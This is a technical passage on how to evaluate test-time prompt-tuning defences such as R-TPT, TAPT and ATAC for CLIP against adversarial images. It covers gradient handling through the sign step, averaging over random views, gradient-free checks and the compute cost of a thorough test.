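$$F(x)=\sum_{i} w_i(x)\;p\big(t_i(x);\,P'(x)\big),\qquad P'(x)=P-0.005\;\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_P\,\mathcal H(x;P).$$

P is the standard prompt, P′ the tuned one, w_i the weight of view t_i(x), and 𝓗 the mean entropy of the selected views. The published attacks on R-TPT raise the loss of the unaugmented image under a fixed prompt, so they do not use the tuned prompt, the augmented views, or the views' weights and entropy.

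The features and weights present little difficulty for an attacker because both have usable gradients, except where AugMix applies an operation such as reducing the number of colour levels. Attackers usually handle such operations with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

The tuned prompt is harder to handle because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. A small change to the pixels usually leaves every sign unchanged, so even a correct gradient of the whole system would show almost no influence of the image on the prompt. But a larger change flips some of the signs and produces a different prompt. A test that relied on this gradient could therefore overestimate the defence, as happened with the rounding defences of 2018.

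A tester can deal with this in two ways. The more thorough method uses the real sign function in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass, as in BPDA. This requires second derivatives, because the prompt step is itself a gradient and the attacker needs to know how it changes with the pixels. The other method, which needs less computation, recomputes the tuned prompt at every step of the attack and treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient. Croce and colleagues used this kind of shortcut in 2022 to break a defence that its designers thought was too hard to differentiate.

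An attack that ignores how the image influences the tuning is probably good enough for a first test of R-TPT, since tuning adds only 1.5 to 2 points of robust accuracy to the weighted average. This shortcut is riskier for TAPT, where the test-time step raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 21.2% to 48.2%, so the attack might miss the most important part of the defence.

The attack also has to average over R-TPT's random views, but a single prediction already averages over 64 images. If the views' gradients vary independently, the noise in their average is about an eighth of the noise in one view's gradient. Averaging over 16 complete predictions reduces it by another factor of four. Sixteen may be more than necessary, since one draw per step was enough against the random defences of 2017. A tester could start with one prediction per step and add more until accuracy stops falling.

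Testers should score an attack on fresh random views. They should repeat the prediction several times and report the average, because a single mistake may not recur on the next draw.

Attacks that use no gradients provide an independent check on the strength of a gradient attack. They submit slightly different images and use only the returned labels. If they fool the defence on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is too weak. If they fail, that proves less, because they are inefficient and a randomised defence gives them inconsistent labels. The usual checks with longer attacks and larger budgets also apply.

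### The cost of such a test

Sheng and colleagues measured 0.58 seconds for one R-TPT prediction. An attack with 100 steps and 16 random draws per step needs 1,600 predictions, and

$$1{,}600\times 0.58\text{ s}=928\text{ s},$$

or about 15 and a half minutes per image, before counting the attack's backward passes. The figure depends on the hardware and the implementation:

| Measured by | GPU | One prediction | 1,600 predictions | 1,000 images |
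|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | RTX 4090 | 0.18 s | 4.7 min | 3.3 days |
| Sheng and colleagues | RTX 3090 | 0.58 s | 15.5 min | 10.7 days |
| Su and Balogh | RTX A6000 | 0.92 s | 24.4 min | 17.0 days |

The backward passes could triple these times, so the test in the middle row might take one GPU a month. A gradient-free attack is even slower and, with 10,000 queries per image, would take more than an hour and a half per image.

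The computation required helps explain why researchers prefer to attack undefended CLIP, but a useful first test needs much less. R-TPT with 16 images instead of 64 takes 0.20 seconds per prediction and loses only one point of accuracy on UCF101. A tester could attack this version with one prediction per step, then run the full defence on the resulting images. For 200 images and 100 steps, the predictions would take a little over an hour on an RTX 3090, or about three hours with backward passes. The random error would be at most about 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to rank two similar defences but small enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 41% to 10%.

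Defences applied during training are easier to test. In the same comparison by Sheng and colleagues, training a prompt on attacked images took 208 seconds in total. Such a prompt doesn't change at test time, so each attack step requires only an ordinary CLIP prediction and its gradient.

### Robustness and the price of an attack

If an attack requires a lot of resources, that can protect a system in practice, but it doesn't raise robust accuracy, which depends only on whether a harmful perturbation exists within the budget.

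Su and Balogh count the extra time needed to attack ATAC as a benefit of the defence. Their Lure attack took 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC, more than four times the 0.15 seconds it took against TTC. Even at the slower rate, an attacker could process 1,000 images in about 11 minutes.

ATAC takes about 0.018 seconds per image, so attacking an image takes about 35 times as much computing time as defending one. But the defender has to process every image, including the clean ones, so it spends more computing time in total than the attacker if fewer than one image in 35 is an attack. For R-TPT, with 1,600 predictions per attack, the two totals are equal when one image in 1,600 is an attack, or about one in 4,800 if backward passes triple the attacker's computing time. An attacker can also reuse a finished image many times, and the defender has to process it again each time.

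A tester can separate the two kinds of protection by running the attack for longer. Accuracy that levels off as the number of steps, draws and restarts grows may reflect real robustness, while accuracy that is still falling when the test ends partly reflects how much computing time the tester had. The adaptive attacks on ATAC ran for only ten steps, whereas the 2022 attack on random transformations needed more than a thousand before accuracy levelled off. A hundred steps against ATAC would take about 6.5 seconds per image, so testing how much of the remaining 7.7% survives would take little computing time.
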